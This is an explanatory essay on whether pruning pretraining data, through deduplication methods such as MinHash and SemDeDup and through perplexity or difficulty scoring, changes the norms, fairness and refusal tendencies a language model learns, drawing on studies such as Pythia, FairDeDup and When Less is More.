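# Does pruning pretraining data change the norms and dispositions a language model learns?

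## The question and the argument it turns on

Data pruning is the removal of documents from a collection of text before a language model trains on it. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It learns most of what it knows during pretraining, a long first stage of training on a corpus that developers assemble mainly from web pages. Developers prune the corpus to save computing time, to keep the model from memorizing passages that recur many times, and to raise its scores on tests of ability.

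The same corpus contains text about how people should behave, such as professional codes, advice columns, and arguments over what people owe one another. Some of this text belongs to the long tail, the many kinds of content that each occur only a few times in a corpus. For example, a rule specific to one trade or a view that few people hold may appear in only a handful of documents. Pruning might change how strongly this text influences the trained model, how readily the model refuses harmful requests, and how it handles minority points of view, but almost no one has tested this directly.

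### How developers make a corpus

Most pipelines start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives numbers for each step. The developers began with 252.6 billion crawled documents. They used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Exact copies made up 67% of those, and deduplication, which keeps one copy of each text, cut the total to 9.7 billion.

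One classifier then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics, and another ranked them by quality within each topic. The developers trained many small models on different topic mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would give the best test scores. The chosen mixture is weighted heavily toward science, mathematics and software. Within each topic, they favoured the highest-ranked text and repeated some of it up to seven times. The final mix has 5.9 trillion tokens and draws on 3.15 billion distinct web documents, about one in eighty of those crawled.

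Other developers use the same stages with different tools. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes separate steps for detecting prohibited content with a classifier, removing duplicates and applying quality models. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) adds a perplexity filter, which scores each document by how poorly a small model predicts its text. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) started from collections that others had already filtered, so deduplication removed only 11.6% of the tokens. It then selected text by its estimated effect on a set of target capabilities. Under such a rule, a document about conduct gets a high score only if it is expected to help with those capabilities.

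A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations, some of which show an assistant refusing a harmful request. In preference training, it trains on pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. Post-training is short compared with pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3*, post-training took about 9 days and pretraining about 47. Those 47 days include midtraining, a brief late stage on selected text that used 100 billion tokens per run.

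### What counts as pruning

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes every selection method as a function that scores each document and a rule that uses the score to decide how many times the document appears in the training data. Filtering includes a document once or not at all, while mixing, also called reweighting, can include it any whole number of times.

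Pruning and filtering look identical in this scheme because both set some documents to zero, but they remove documents for different reasons. A quality filter drops pages that differ from a chosen standard of good text, and a toxicity filter drops pages with abusive or explicit content. Pruning here means dropping a document because it seems unnecessary for training: another copy exists (deduplication), a difficulty score marks it as too easy or too hard, or a small representative subset (a coreset) can replace the full dataset. Deduplication keeps an abusive rant that appears only once but drops the fortieth copy of a medical code of ethics, while a toxicity filter drops the rant and keeps the code. Experiments with toxicity filters are therefore good evidence about how removing a kind of text affects a model, but poor evidence about which text pruning would remove.

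Reweighting can partly undo pruning. *FineWeb2* (2025), which presents a multilingual corpus, deduplicates the data and then repeats some of the surviving documents, taking into account how many copies each originally had.

Adding text is a different intervention from pruning it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person moral reflections, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of their pretraining documents. The resulting models behaved better on several measures. This is evidence that pretraining text can shape conduct, but the added text was uniform, explicit and spread over about 51 million documents. No rare norm on the web appears that uniformly, explicitly and often.

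### Three tests of whether a model has internalized a norm

A norm is a standard of conduct that a text states, assumes or illustrates. A model might "internalize" a norm by being able to state it when asked, by being able to recognise a breach when one is described, or by following it by default when nobody has brought it up. Only the last is a disposition, meaning what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can state or recognise.

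A model may correctly explain that people shouldn't pass on a colleague's medical details, and mark as wrong an email that does so. The same model may still include an employee's diagnosis when a manager asks it to summarize the week's messages. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) describes a similar gap in AI agents, which can judge that a question has no knowable answer and still commit to one when they receive fabricated evidence.

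Different measures of conduct can also give different results. When Minder and colleagues inserted their reflections from the start of pretraining, the models were best at picking the option that complied with the written values and at choosing safely in moral dilemmas. Inserting the reflections only during midtraining barely helped on those measures, but it was enough to make models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The test of written values was multiple choice, so it measured something closer to recognising a norm than to following one. A study of pruning that reports a single score for "alignment" could miss a real change or overstate a small one.

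### Exposure count, corpus share and share within the topic

Suppose some documents in a corpus take a position on a question, say that a doctor may never lie to a patient. Pruning can change three quantities. The exposure count, *n*, is the number of times the model trains on a text that takes this position, counting repeats. The corpus share is the fraction of all training text, also counting repeats, that comes from these texts. The share within the topic is *n*/(*n* + *m*), where *m* is the same count for texts that take other positions on the question.

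How pruning changes the exposure count depends on what the developer does with the computing time it frees. Suppose the unpruned run reads its corpus once, and the pruner keeps a fraction *k* of all text and a fraction *s* of the texts that take the position. If the developer trains once on the remaining text and stops, the exposure count falls to *s* times its old value. If the developer has the model reread the remaining text until it has processed as many tokens as before, the model reads each surviving text 1/*k* times on average, and the exposure count becomes *s*/*k* times its old value. With rereading, a position loses exposures only when the pruner removes its texts at a higher rate than text in general, and gains exposures when the rate is lower. The corpus share becomes *s*/*k* times its old value whether or not the model rereads. The share within the topic does not depend on *k*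 and changes only when the pruner removes texts on the two sides of the question at different rates.

The best-known matched models differ in how often they reread their data as well as in the data itself. For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes on the Pile, an English corpus of 334 billion tokens, and a second set of the same sizes on a deduplicated copy of 207 billion tokens. Every model processed about 300 billion tokens, so the original models saw about 90% of their corpus, while the deduplicated ones went through theirs about 1.45 times. On average, the deduplicated models saw a page with only one copy in the Pile 1.6 times as often as the original models did. Comparing the two sets therefore mixes the effect of fewer copies with the effect of more rereading. For this reason, *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate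 About Repetition* (2026) does not treat the pair as a clean change of corpus.

Developers now also commonly train on the same text more than once. According to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), they have used up the high-quality public text and have to make several passes, although exact repeats harm the model. The number of passes affects whether removing text helps. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of it. With little computing power, models trained on the filtered versions predicted text better. But models of 330 million parameters or more that made enough passes predicted text best when trained on the unfiltered sample. These results measure how well models predict text, so they don't show how filtering affects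 norms.

### The argument

The case that pruning changes a model's conduct rests on four premises:

1. Pruning removes some value-relevant text disproportionately.
2. How well a model learns rare content depends on how much of it remains.
3. Dispositions depend on such content.
4. The difference survives post-training.

All four have to hold. If pruning removes value-relevant text only at the same rate as other text, repeating the remaining data restores the lost exposures, and a shorter training run loses them just as any shorter run would. Pruning could also have the opposite effect. Albalak and colleagues note that methods which favour variety spread a corpus over a broader range of documents and can reduce memorization and bias. Deduplication might strengthen a norm that three obscure pages state once each, and weaken one that appears often only because it was reposted.

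If a model learns rare content as well from two readings as from twenty, pruning changes what it learns only when nearly all of that content is removed. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) hints at this in an experiment that trained models on safety text in the last window of pretraining. A single pass over 219 million tokens gave most of the benefit of repeated passes in reducing the loss of refusals during later preference training. But that much text on one theme, concentrated at the end of pretraining, is very different from rare content.

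Dispositions might also come from frequent patterns in the corpus, or from post-training alone. In either case, pruning rare text would change what a model can describe but not how it behaves. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a one-billion-parameter model's preference for stereotyped sentences formed within roughly the first 7% of pretraining. The preference tracked how often the relevant words occur together in the corpus, and they conjecture that stereotypes are high-frequency patterns. But a stereotype is a common association almost by definition, so the finding may not apply to a norm that few texts state. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) draws a related distinction between knowledge and disposition: filtering out a whole scientific field seems to build durable safeguards into a model, while filtering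 for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or refusal, does not.

Lastly, post-training might remove whatever differences pruning made. Pruning would then matter to people who use base models or build on them, but hardly at all to users of the finished assistant. The evidence is divided. The stereotype scores that Yahia and colleagues measured stayed largely stable through post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) treats pretraining as a starting point whose effects persist in the post-trained model. But *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews mixed results, in which some effects of added text last through reinforcement learning and others tend to disappear when developers train the model to reason.

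If a premise is false, this argument fails, but pruning could still be harmful. It could change the model's behavior in another way, for instance by making the model more or less capable in general.

### The direct test

An experiment could address the question without relying on the premises. Researchers would train models that differ only in pruning, give them identical post-training and compare their behavior. A good version would include an unpruned model, a pruned model that reads its corpus once, and a pruned model that rereads its corpus until it has read as much text as the unpruned one. It would also include a model trained after removing the same amount of text at random, to separate the effect of which text was removed from the effect of how much. Researchers should train each model with several random seeds, which set its starting values and the order of its data, and then run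 all three tests of internalization.

The experiment by Minder and colleagues is a template for this. They trained one model on unchanged data, one on filtered data and several on data with added reflections, then gave them all the same post-training. To keep the runs comparable, they left the harmful documents (5.5% of the tokens) in the filtered model's training stream but switched off learning on them. However, their filter picks out documents for being harmful, so it is not a pruner.

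For deduplication, the closest evidence is a comparison by Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*. They gave Pythia models pairs of neutral sentences that differ only in "he" or "she" and counted how often a model had no clear preference. On the shortest sentences, the deduplicated model was less fair at four of seven sizes and fairer at three, with differences ranging from 17 points worse to 7 points better. Deduplication did change these models, since *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the deduplicated ones memorize less of their training data. But each fairness comparison rests on one pair of training runs, and differences due to chance can be large. Yahia and colleagues found that across ten runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in seed, scores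 for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points, although the overall score on the same benchmark varied by only 4. A base model's preference between pronouns is also very different from an assistant's conduct.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) released 1,050 matched models, a larger set, in *DataDecide*. The models cover 25 data recipes, 14 sizes and three seeds, but were tested only on ability. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) later gave the one-billion-parameter models the same safety post-training in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They found that the recipe explained 49% of the variance in how often a model failed to refuse, and the individual pretraining run explained 32%, so the corpus matters to refusal even after identical post-training. However, the recipes vary in sources, filters and mixture, and no two differ in deduplication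 alone.

Cost is one reason the direct test is missing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls experiments on pretraining data expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. At the $2.75 million that *Olmo 3* reports for its 32-billion-parameter model, training four versions with three seeds each would cost $33 million. Small models are far cheaper to train, but their results can mislead. Minder and colleagues found that early reflections outperformed late ones in risky dilemmas by about 4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 19 points for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on five times as much text.

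## Deduplication: which copies go and what remains

Deduplication is a good place to start testing the first premise, that pruning removes some value-relevant text disproportionately, because its rules are explicit. Anyone can take two documents and work out whether a deduplicator would treat them as copies. The main methods look for different kinds of copies: a long passage in the same words, a whole document with mostly the same short phrases, or a document with roughly the same meaning.

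### How each method finds copies

Exact-substring matching looks for long passages that occur word for word in more than one place. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) introduces a version that works on web-scale corpora. The method joins all the documents into one long sequence and lists every suffix (the text from a given position to the end) in alphabetical order. Suffixes that begin with the same passage end up next to each other, so a single scan finds every repeat. When two documents share a run of at least 50 tokens, the method deletes that run from one of them and leaves the rest of the document.

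MinHash compares whole documents. The program breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five tokens. The similarity of two documents, *s*, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. Calculating this for every pair would take too long. Instead, the program turns each sequence into an effectively random number and keeps only the smallest numbers as the document's signature, which tends to match those of similar documents. With the settings that Lee and colleagues chose, a pair becomes a candidate for removal as duplicates with probability 1 − (1 − *s*²⁰)⁴⁵⁰. That is 99.5% for a similarity of 0.8, about 30% for 0.7 and less than 0.1% for 0.5. For each candidate pair, the program counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other. If they come to less than a fifth of the longer document's length, it treats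 the two as duplicates. It then links duplicates into groups and keeps one document from each group.

Semantic deduplication compares documents by meaning. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method in which a language model first converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for documents with similar content. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into clusters (11,000 for text), and the program compares only documents in the same cluster. It calculates the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, and treats pairs above a threshold as copies. From each group of copies, it keeps the document least similar to the centre of its cluster.

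Substring matching and MinHash can only remove text that shares wording with other text. They remove the most from whatever people repost most and keep pages that appear only once, however unusual their content, so those pages become a larger share of the corpus.

Semantic deduplication gives one-off text no such protection, and how much it removes depends on a threshold, which Abbas and colleagues set by hand to reach the corpus size they want. When they applied the method to C4, a cleaned-up corpus from Common Crawl, strict thresholds removed pages built from a template, in which only a name or a place changed. Looser thresholds also removed differently worded advertisements for Nike shoes. The justification is that each additional similar document adds less new information, and eventually almost none. That is plausible for shoe advertisements but less so for opinions, because the number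 of people who independently hold a view is itself information.

### Four hard cases

Suppose 2,000 organisations post the same code of conduct, each with its own name and contact address. A check for identical pages misses these copies. If each page has 1,000 five-token sequences from the code and 100 of its own, two pages share 1,000 of their 1,200 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.83, and MinHash almost certainly flags them. But if each organisation puts the code in a handbook with 1,000 sequences of its own, the similarity is only 0.33 and the code stays in every handbook. Exact-substring matching would remove it from the handbooks too.

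Now suppose that 20 essays, each in its author's own words, argue against one of the code's rules. Before deduplication, 2,000 of the 2,020 texts on the question support the rule, or 99%. If one copy of the code remains, 1 of 21 does, or about 5%. Real cases would be less extreme, because a widely adopted code also prompts summaries, commentary and news stories, which survive. Still, deduplication favours positions that people put in their own words over positions that they endorse by copying, as an organisation does when it posts a code it didn't write.

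The method can also separate a rule from its source. Lee and colleagues point out that attributions often recur across documents, so deleting repeated passages could remove only the attribution. A model might then learn a rule without learning which professional body issued it.

Deduplication's effect on a scripture with many editions is harder to predict. Two translations rarely share 50 tokens in a row or many five-token sequences, so both usually survive substring matching and MinHash. Even copies of the same translation can survive if their formatting differs. For example, if one website prints verse numbers and another omits them, and each verse has 25 one-token words, the longest shared run is only 25 tokens. The two copies have a similarity of 0.7, so MinHash flags them only about 30% of the time. Semantic deduplication could remove both the extra copies and the other translations,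 including translations that differ over a word on which a moral teaching depends.

Substring matching removes only repeats of at least 50 tokens, so it leaves in place a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", however often it occurs. MinHash removes a document containing the refusal only if the rest of the document also matches another. The length limit had a visible effect in a corpus of single news sentences that Lee and colleagues tested, where about 90% of entries had fewer than 50 tokens and substring matching removed only an eighth as much as MinHash. Semantic deduplication might remove some refusals that appear in similar conversations. Abbas and colleagues take a document's embedding from its last token, so transcripts that end in the same refusal could look more alike than their requests are.

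The last case is a pair of testimonies in which people from different ethnic groups each describe being evicted. They share a subject and a sequence of events but almost no wording, so substring matching and MinHash keep both. Semantic deduplication might remove one as redundant if the threshold is loose enough. It keeps the account furthest from the cluster's centre, which might favour the less common group, since an account from that group may lie further out when most of the cluster comes from the other. But the embedding may reflect mainly the topic and hardly reflect who is speaking. In that case, the choice is close to random, and the testimony kept will usually come from the group with more accounts.

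### What happened to language models

Lee and colleagues compared models trained on C4 and on two deduplicated versions of it. C4's developers had already removed many repeats, but substring matching still found 7.2% of its tokens in duplicate passages, and MinHash marked 3.0% of its documents as near-duplicates. In a corpus of news articles, the figures were 19.4% and 13.6%. Much of the duplicate text in C4 was computer-generated, such as flight offers that differed only in cities and dates. In the news corpora, many duplicates were the same article published on several websites. Lee and colleagues did not classify the removed text any further, so it is unclear from their results how much of it concerned conduct.

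The researchers then had each 1.5-billion-parameter model write 100,000 passages without a prompt. For the model trained for one pass on the original C4, 1.9% of the generated tokens were in runs of 50 or more copied from the training data. For the models trained on deduplicated versions, the figure was between 0.14% and 0.19%, about ten times lower. All the models predicted held-out pages about equally well when those pages had no near copy in C4, but the models trained on deduplicated data did worse on pages that had one. This is what one would expect if deduplication weakens the learning of repeated text and leaves the learning of other text mostly unchanged.

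Deduplication does not weaken all repeated text, though. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested the same models on passages grouped by how often they had occurred in the original C4. Among passages with fewer than 35 occurrences, the model trained on the original memorized 3.6%, and the model trained after substring matching memorized 1.2%. For passages with more than about 100, deduplication did not reduce memorization. Carlini and colleagues suggest that any method fast enough for such a large corpus misses some copies, and that what counts as a copy depends on the definition. If so, a code of conduct with 2,000 copies may keep many more than one, and its position would weaken less than in the example above.

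*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* counts a sequence as memorized if a model given its first 32 tokens reproduces the next 32 exactly. By this measure, the deduplicated Pythia models also memorize only somewhat less than the originals. One possible reason is that they are trained on more passes over their data, which restores some of the lost repetition.

Deduplication removes little of the rare text that models memorize, because most of that text has few copies. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measured memorization as how much better models predict a document when it was in their training data than when it was not. This difference tended to be smaller for documents with more duplicates, and it was generally low for template pages with many near copies.

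None of these measurements concerns conduct. The closest comparison of the two Pythia versions is a study of gender by Belem and colleagues, who found that deduplication had no consistent effect on fairness across five sets of sentences. At 12 billion parameters, however, the deduplicated model had a stronger gender preference than the original, in the same direction. On short sentences written to avoid gender associations, both versions preferred "she" more often than "he", by 21 percentage points in the original and 49 in the deduplicated model. On sentences about occupations, both preferred "he", and the gap was 55 points in the original and 72 in the deduplicated model. Each version was trained only once, so chance could explain these differences. The gender experiment that Biderman and colleagues ran on Pythia changed the pronouns in the training data, so it is not evidence about deduplication.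 There seems to be no published comparison of the two versions on toxicity or attitudes.

### Current practice

Developers now remove far more duplicates than these early studies did. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the data for an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company began with 245 billion web pages, and removing pages with identical text left 97 billion. It then divided the pages by subject and removed near-duplicates, which it identified with MinHash and then a check of edit distance. In the four domains with reported figures, this step removed 52.6% of the remaining tokens, ranging from 36.0% in mathematics to 53.4% in general English text. No stage compares embeddings, so two differently worded accounts of the same experience should both remain.

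Text that appears only once can still be removed, because Reflection accepts some false matches in exchange for speed and sometimes skips the edit-distance check for very long documents and very repetitive groups. When it finds a match, it keeps the copy from the preferred source or the one with the higher quality score. Which copy it keeps doesn't matter when the pages are identical, but it could matter if only one copy includes a dissenting commentary.

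The quality filters that follow deduplication cut general English text from 47.0 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion, a loss of 86%. Reflection then deliberately repeats the remaining English text, about 1.5 times on average and up to about twice for the pages with the highest quality scores. How often a page appears in training therefore depends mainly on the quality score a classifier gives it and hardly at all on how many people reposted it.

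Semantic deduplication is also easy to adopt, since NVIDIA includes a version based on SemDeDup in NeMo Curator, its software for preparing training data. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a pipeline that first matches wording and then compares embeddings. Some of its clusters contained hundreds of thousands of documents, and in the most repetitive, 99.96% were duplicates. Pipelines usually apply a fixed similarity threshold, such as 0.95, but *CuraWeb* uses a weighted vote for pairs between 0.90 and 1.00 because a fixed threshold removes too much near the boundary. It reports that the vote keeps more of the technical documents. The vote might also keep two testimonies that a fixed threshold would treat as duplicates, but only if their similarity falls in that range.

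### FairDeDup: the effect on social groups

The most direct test of whether semantic deduplication treats social groups differently used image-caption models. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with descriptions, on LAION-400M, a web collection with 375 million image-caption pairs still available. One model trained on all the available pairs, one on the half that SemDeDup kept, and one on the half that a modified method, FairDeDup, kept. Removing half the data changed accuracy on six standard benchmarks by less than one percentage point.

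The researchers then had the models sort photographs of people into 52 categories, mainly occupations. For each category, they compared how often a model recognised members of two groups. The absolute difference between the groups would be zero if the model treated them equally. The table gives this difference first as an average over the categories, then for the category where it was largest.

| Groups compared | Measure | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
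|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine presentation | Average | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| | Largest | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| Lighter and darker skin | Average | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| | Largest | 0.354 | 0.342 | 0.320 |
| Middle-aged and younger | Average | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| | Largest | 0.268 | 0.230 | 0.225 |
| Middle-aged and older | Average | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.087 |
| | Largest | 0.252 | 0.248 | 0.153 |

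With SemDeDup, gender differences grew on both measures. For skin tone, the average difference grew and the largest one shrank slightly. Age differences became smaller.

A second test gave similar results. Slyman and colleagues searched a set of face photographs with captions such as "a photo of a smart person" and compared each group's share of the top 1,000 results with its share of the whole set. Skew is the natural logarithm of the first share divided by the second, so it is zero when a group appears in proportion. After SemDeDup, the skew of the most over-represented gender grew by 24% and that of the most under-represented gender by 40%. For race and age, the advantage of the most favoured group shrank by 7%, but the disadvantage of the least favoured group grew by 7% for race and 14% for age.

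FairDeDup changes only the rule for which copy to keep. Abbas and colleagues had already found that this choice hardly affects accuracy. Their models scored between 66.7% and 66.9% on a standard image test whether the program kept typical, unusual or random images. Slyman and colleagues used the choice to try to keep demographic groups represented. They wrote descriptions of 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity, and converted each into an embedding. Within each cluster, the program tracks how closely the images it has kept match each description on average. From the next group of duplicates, it keeps the image that best matches the description with the lowest average so far.

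This rule did better than SemDeDup on every measure of gender, race and skin tone, and it brought some differences below those of the model trained on all the data. But it did worse on the average difference between middle-aged and younger people, and it increased the over-representation of the most favoured age group in the search results.

To see which images each method drops, the researchers also deduplicated a smaller collection with labels for gender, skin tone and age. SemDeDup lowered the share of images showing people outside the majority gender from 32.9% to 31.9%, while FairDeDup lowered it only to 32.3%. The pattern was the same for skin tone and age. SemDeDup's rule of keeping the image furthest from the cluster's centre therefore didn't protect minorities here, although one might have expected it to.

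The changes in composition are only about one percentage point, so the choice of images may not fully explain the differences between the models. Every model also made 16 passes through its data, so the models trained on half the data took half as many training steps. The main comparison has no control model trained on a random half of the data.

These results show that a deduplicator can leave accuracy almost unchanged while altering how a model treats groups of people. But they come from images and captions, so they don't show that a language model would learn different norms. The remedy would be harder to apply to text. Developers would have to list the viewpoints they want to protect and use an embedding model that can distinguish them even in documents on the same topic.

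## Difficulty scores and coresets: what counts as dispensable

Deduplication drops a document because it resembles another, whereas difficulty scoring rates each document on its own. The score measures how badly a model predicts the document's text, and the developer drops documents whose scores fall in a chosen part of the range. The developer may therefore remove even a page that appears only once, because it is too surprising or too predictable.

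### The scores and the rules for using them

The simplest score is perplexity. For a text *z* of *T* tokens, it is

PPL(*z*) = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log P(*t*ⱼ | earlier tokens)),

where P is the probability that a scoring model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 40 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

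EL2N, short for "error L2-norm", expresses the same kind of mistake as a distance. At each position the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a list written *ŷ*. The correct list, *y*, has a 1 for the token that actually comes next and a 0 for every other. The score is the average distance between the two:

EL2N(*z*) = (1/*T*) Σ ‖*ŷ*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ‖₂.

Each term in an EL2N score lies between 0 and about 1.41, so a single very surprising token can't dominate the score as it can with perplexity. Researchers usually compute EL2N early in training and average it over several models to see which examples a model learns first.

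The forgetting score counts how often a model learns an example and then loses it again:

F(*x*) = the number of checks *i* at which the model gets *x* right, but gets it wrong at check *i* + 1.

It needs a right answer for each example, so it suits labelled data better than running text.

"Memorization" refers to two different scores. The first is a graded form of the 32-token test in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*. It is the share of the continuation that a model gets exactly right:

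M(*z*) = (1/32) Σ 1[predicted token = actual token].

The second is the counterfactual kind, which comes from research on image classifiers:

C(*x*) = P(correct answer if *x* was in the training data) − P(correct answer if it was not).

These two definitions of memorization can rank texts in opposite orders. A code of conduct with 2,000 copies gets a high M, because the model can recite it, and a low C, because leaving out one copy changes almost nothing. An unusual page gets a high C if the model learned its content only from that page. Dropping the "most memorized" text therefore removes common material under M and rare material under C.

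The developer also has to decide which part of the score range to keep. To keep a fraction *k* of the data, they can take the lowest scores, the highest, or the middle, which runs from percentile 50 − 50*k* to percentile 50 + 50*k*. Keeping the middle 30%, for example, drops everything below the 35th percentile and above the 65th. A stratified policy divides the range into bins and samples from each. With perplexity scores, keeping the middle can remove both a stock declaration of principles that a model predicts easily and an unusual argument that it predicts poorly.

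### Three documents with the same perplexity

Suppose a scoring model gives a typical web page a perplexity of about 15. Here are three invented 100-token documents, each with a perplexity of 40, or an average loss of 3.7 per token.

- A scanned hospital leaflet in which the software misread many of the letters. The loss is high almost everywhere, and no amount of further training would make the errors predictable.
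- A notice in standard English from a small guild of river pilots, which forbids members to accept money from a crew they have rescued. The loss averages 2.5 on 80 ordinary tokens and about 8.5 on the 20 that state the unusual rule.
- A newspaper column in Jamaican Patois that urges readers to look after elderly neighbours. The advice is common and the writing is clear, but the scoring model has read very little Patois, so its loss is raised throughout.

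The leaflet is noise, the notice is rare but sound, and the column is written in language unlike the scoring model's training text. A rule that drops every text with a perplexity above 30 removes all three, while one that keeps the most surprising text retains them all. No threshold can separate them, because the score averages away their differences.

The third cause is a known problem in practice. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, warns that perplexity filters keep text that resembles what the scoring model trained on, and that pipelines using them effectively remove minority dialects and languages with little online text. Part of this loss comes from the preceding step, language identification, which is unreliable on the same varieties. Much depends on the scoring model's training data. Older filters used a model trained on a curated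 collection, so a high score meant that a page didn't resemble that collection. More recent methods train the scoring model on a random sample of the corpus they are about to prune, which makes the score closer to a measure of difficulty, although a random sample of the English-language web also contains little Patois.

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, found a way to identify noise in classifiers' training data. They trained a network on half of a dataset, continued training it on the other half, and recorded when it forgot each example from the first half. The network quickly forgot examples with wrong labels, slowly forgot rare ones, and retained those that were merely complex. On a set of small photographs in which 10% of the labels were wrong, how soon the network forgot an example identified wrong labels with an accuracy of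 0.94, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measures from ordinary training, including the forgetting score, ranged from 0.58 to 0.90. Removing examples that the network quickly forgot could improve it, but removing those it was slow to learn made it worse. Pretraining text has no labels that could be wrong, so using the method there would require a new definition of noise.

### What happened to language models

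In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that made perplexity the standard choice. They took 7.6 billion tokens from Common Crawl, already filtered to remove repetition and toxic text, and scored them by perplexity, EL2N and memorization, in the sense of reciting text. For each score, they kept the lowest, middle or highest 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% and trained 124-million-parameter models on these subsets.

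Perplexity was the simplest score and did best. When a 52-billion-parameter model computed the scores, keeping the middle half of the data lowered the trained model's perplexity on held-out pages by 0.97% compared with training on everything, and keeping only the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. No version of pruning by EL2N or memorization beat training on the full dataset. Keeping the easiest text was not the best policy for any of the three scores.

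Every model of this size trained on about 33 billion tokens, which meant almost 15 passes over the data for a model with 30% of it and 4.4 passes for the model with all of it. Pruning therefore increased the number of exposures to text from the middle of the range and removed all exposure to text at either end. If few texts state a norm, exposure to it would increase or decrease depending on where those texts fell in the range.

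Scoring a corpus with a 52-billion-parameter model takes a lot of compute. *Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, 2024) showed that a 125-million-parameter model can choose data for models of one and three billion parameters. The experiments used the Pile, which has 22 varied sources, and Dolma, which is 81% Common Crawl. Keeping half the data raised average accuracy on 33 question-answering tasks in every comparison, by between 0.6 and 2.0 points on a scale where random guessing scores zero. But the best half to keep was the most surprising text on the Pile and text in the middle of the range of surprise on Dolma, so a selection rule chosen on one corpus can be wrong for another.

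Those averages hide two declines. The one-billion-parameter models got worse at predicting held-out text from their original corpus, with perplexity rising from 7.8 to 8.5 on the Pile and from 13.5 to 14.3 on Dolma. Scores for symbolic problem solving also fell in all four comparisons, most sharply for the larger model on the Pile, from 4.9 to 2.9.

Pruning also changed the mix of sources. On the Pile, the shares of two general web collections nearly doubled, while the shares of biomedical papers, scientific preprints and computer code each fell by at least two-thirds. The policy there kept the most surprising text, so it presumably cut these sources because they were predictable. Papers and code follow strict conventions, and so do many professional guidelines. A guideline could score as easy because of its format even if it contains a rule found nowhere else.

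There is little direct evidence on how perplexity pruning affects rare content. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the method on formal languages (sets of strings generated by rules), so that the experimenters knew how common each group of strings was. The experimenters ranked the training strings by perplexity and kept the easiest, middle or hardest third. Two other training schemes gave a lower average loss on new strings than pruning did, with less variation. This suggests that perplexity pruning is an inefficient and uneven way to learn a mixture of common and rare patterns, though strings in a formal language are far simpler than text about conduct.

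### How much data there is

Whether to keep hard or easy examples depends on how many examples there are. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, derived this for a perceptron, a very simple classifier, trained to reproduce another perceptron's answers. They called an example hard if it lay close to the boundary between the two classes learned by a probe, a rough early version of the learner. Keeping the hardest examples gave the lowest error when there were many examples per parameter, but keeping the easiest was better when there were few. The learner gets the rough shape of the boundary from easy examples and can then refine it with hard ones. The researchers also found this reversal in an image classifier.

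They also calculated how far one can prune with an imperfect score. If the probe's boundary is 10 degrees away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a large dataset has no benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) concludes more generally that pruning by score is unsuitable for keeping 30% of the data or less.

Keeping text of middling difficulty worked best for Marion and colleagues and on Dolma, although the theory seems to recommend keeping hard text when a corpus is as large as those used in pretraining, which would favour rare norms. Noise is a likely reason for the difference, because the perceptron's examples all have correct answers, whereas the hardest part of a web crawl includes a lot of garbled text. Abundance may also vary by topic, since a corpus of trillions of tokens can contain only five pages about what a river pilot owes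 to a crew in distress. If the theory applies topic by topic, the plainest of those five pages are worth keeping, and a score for the whole corpus can't take that into account.

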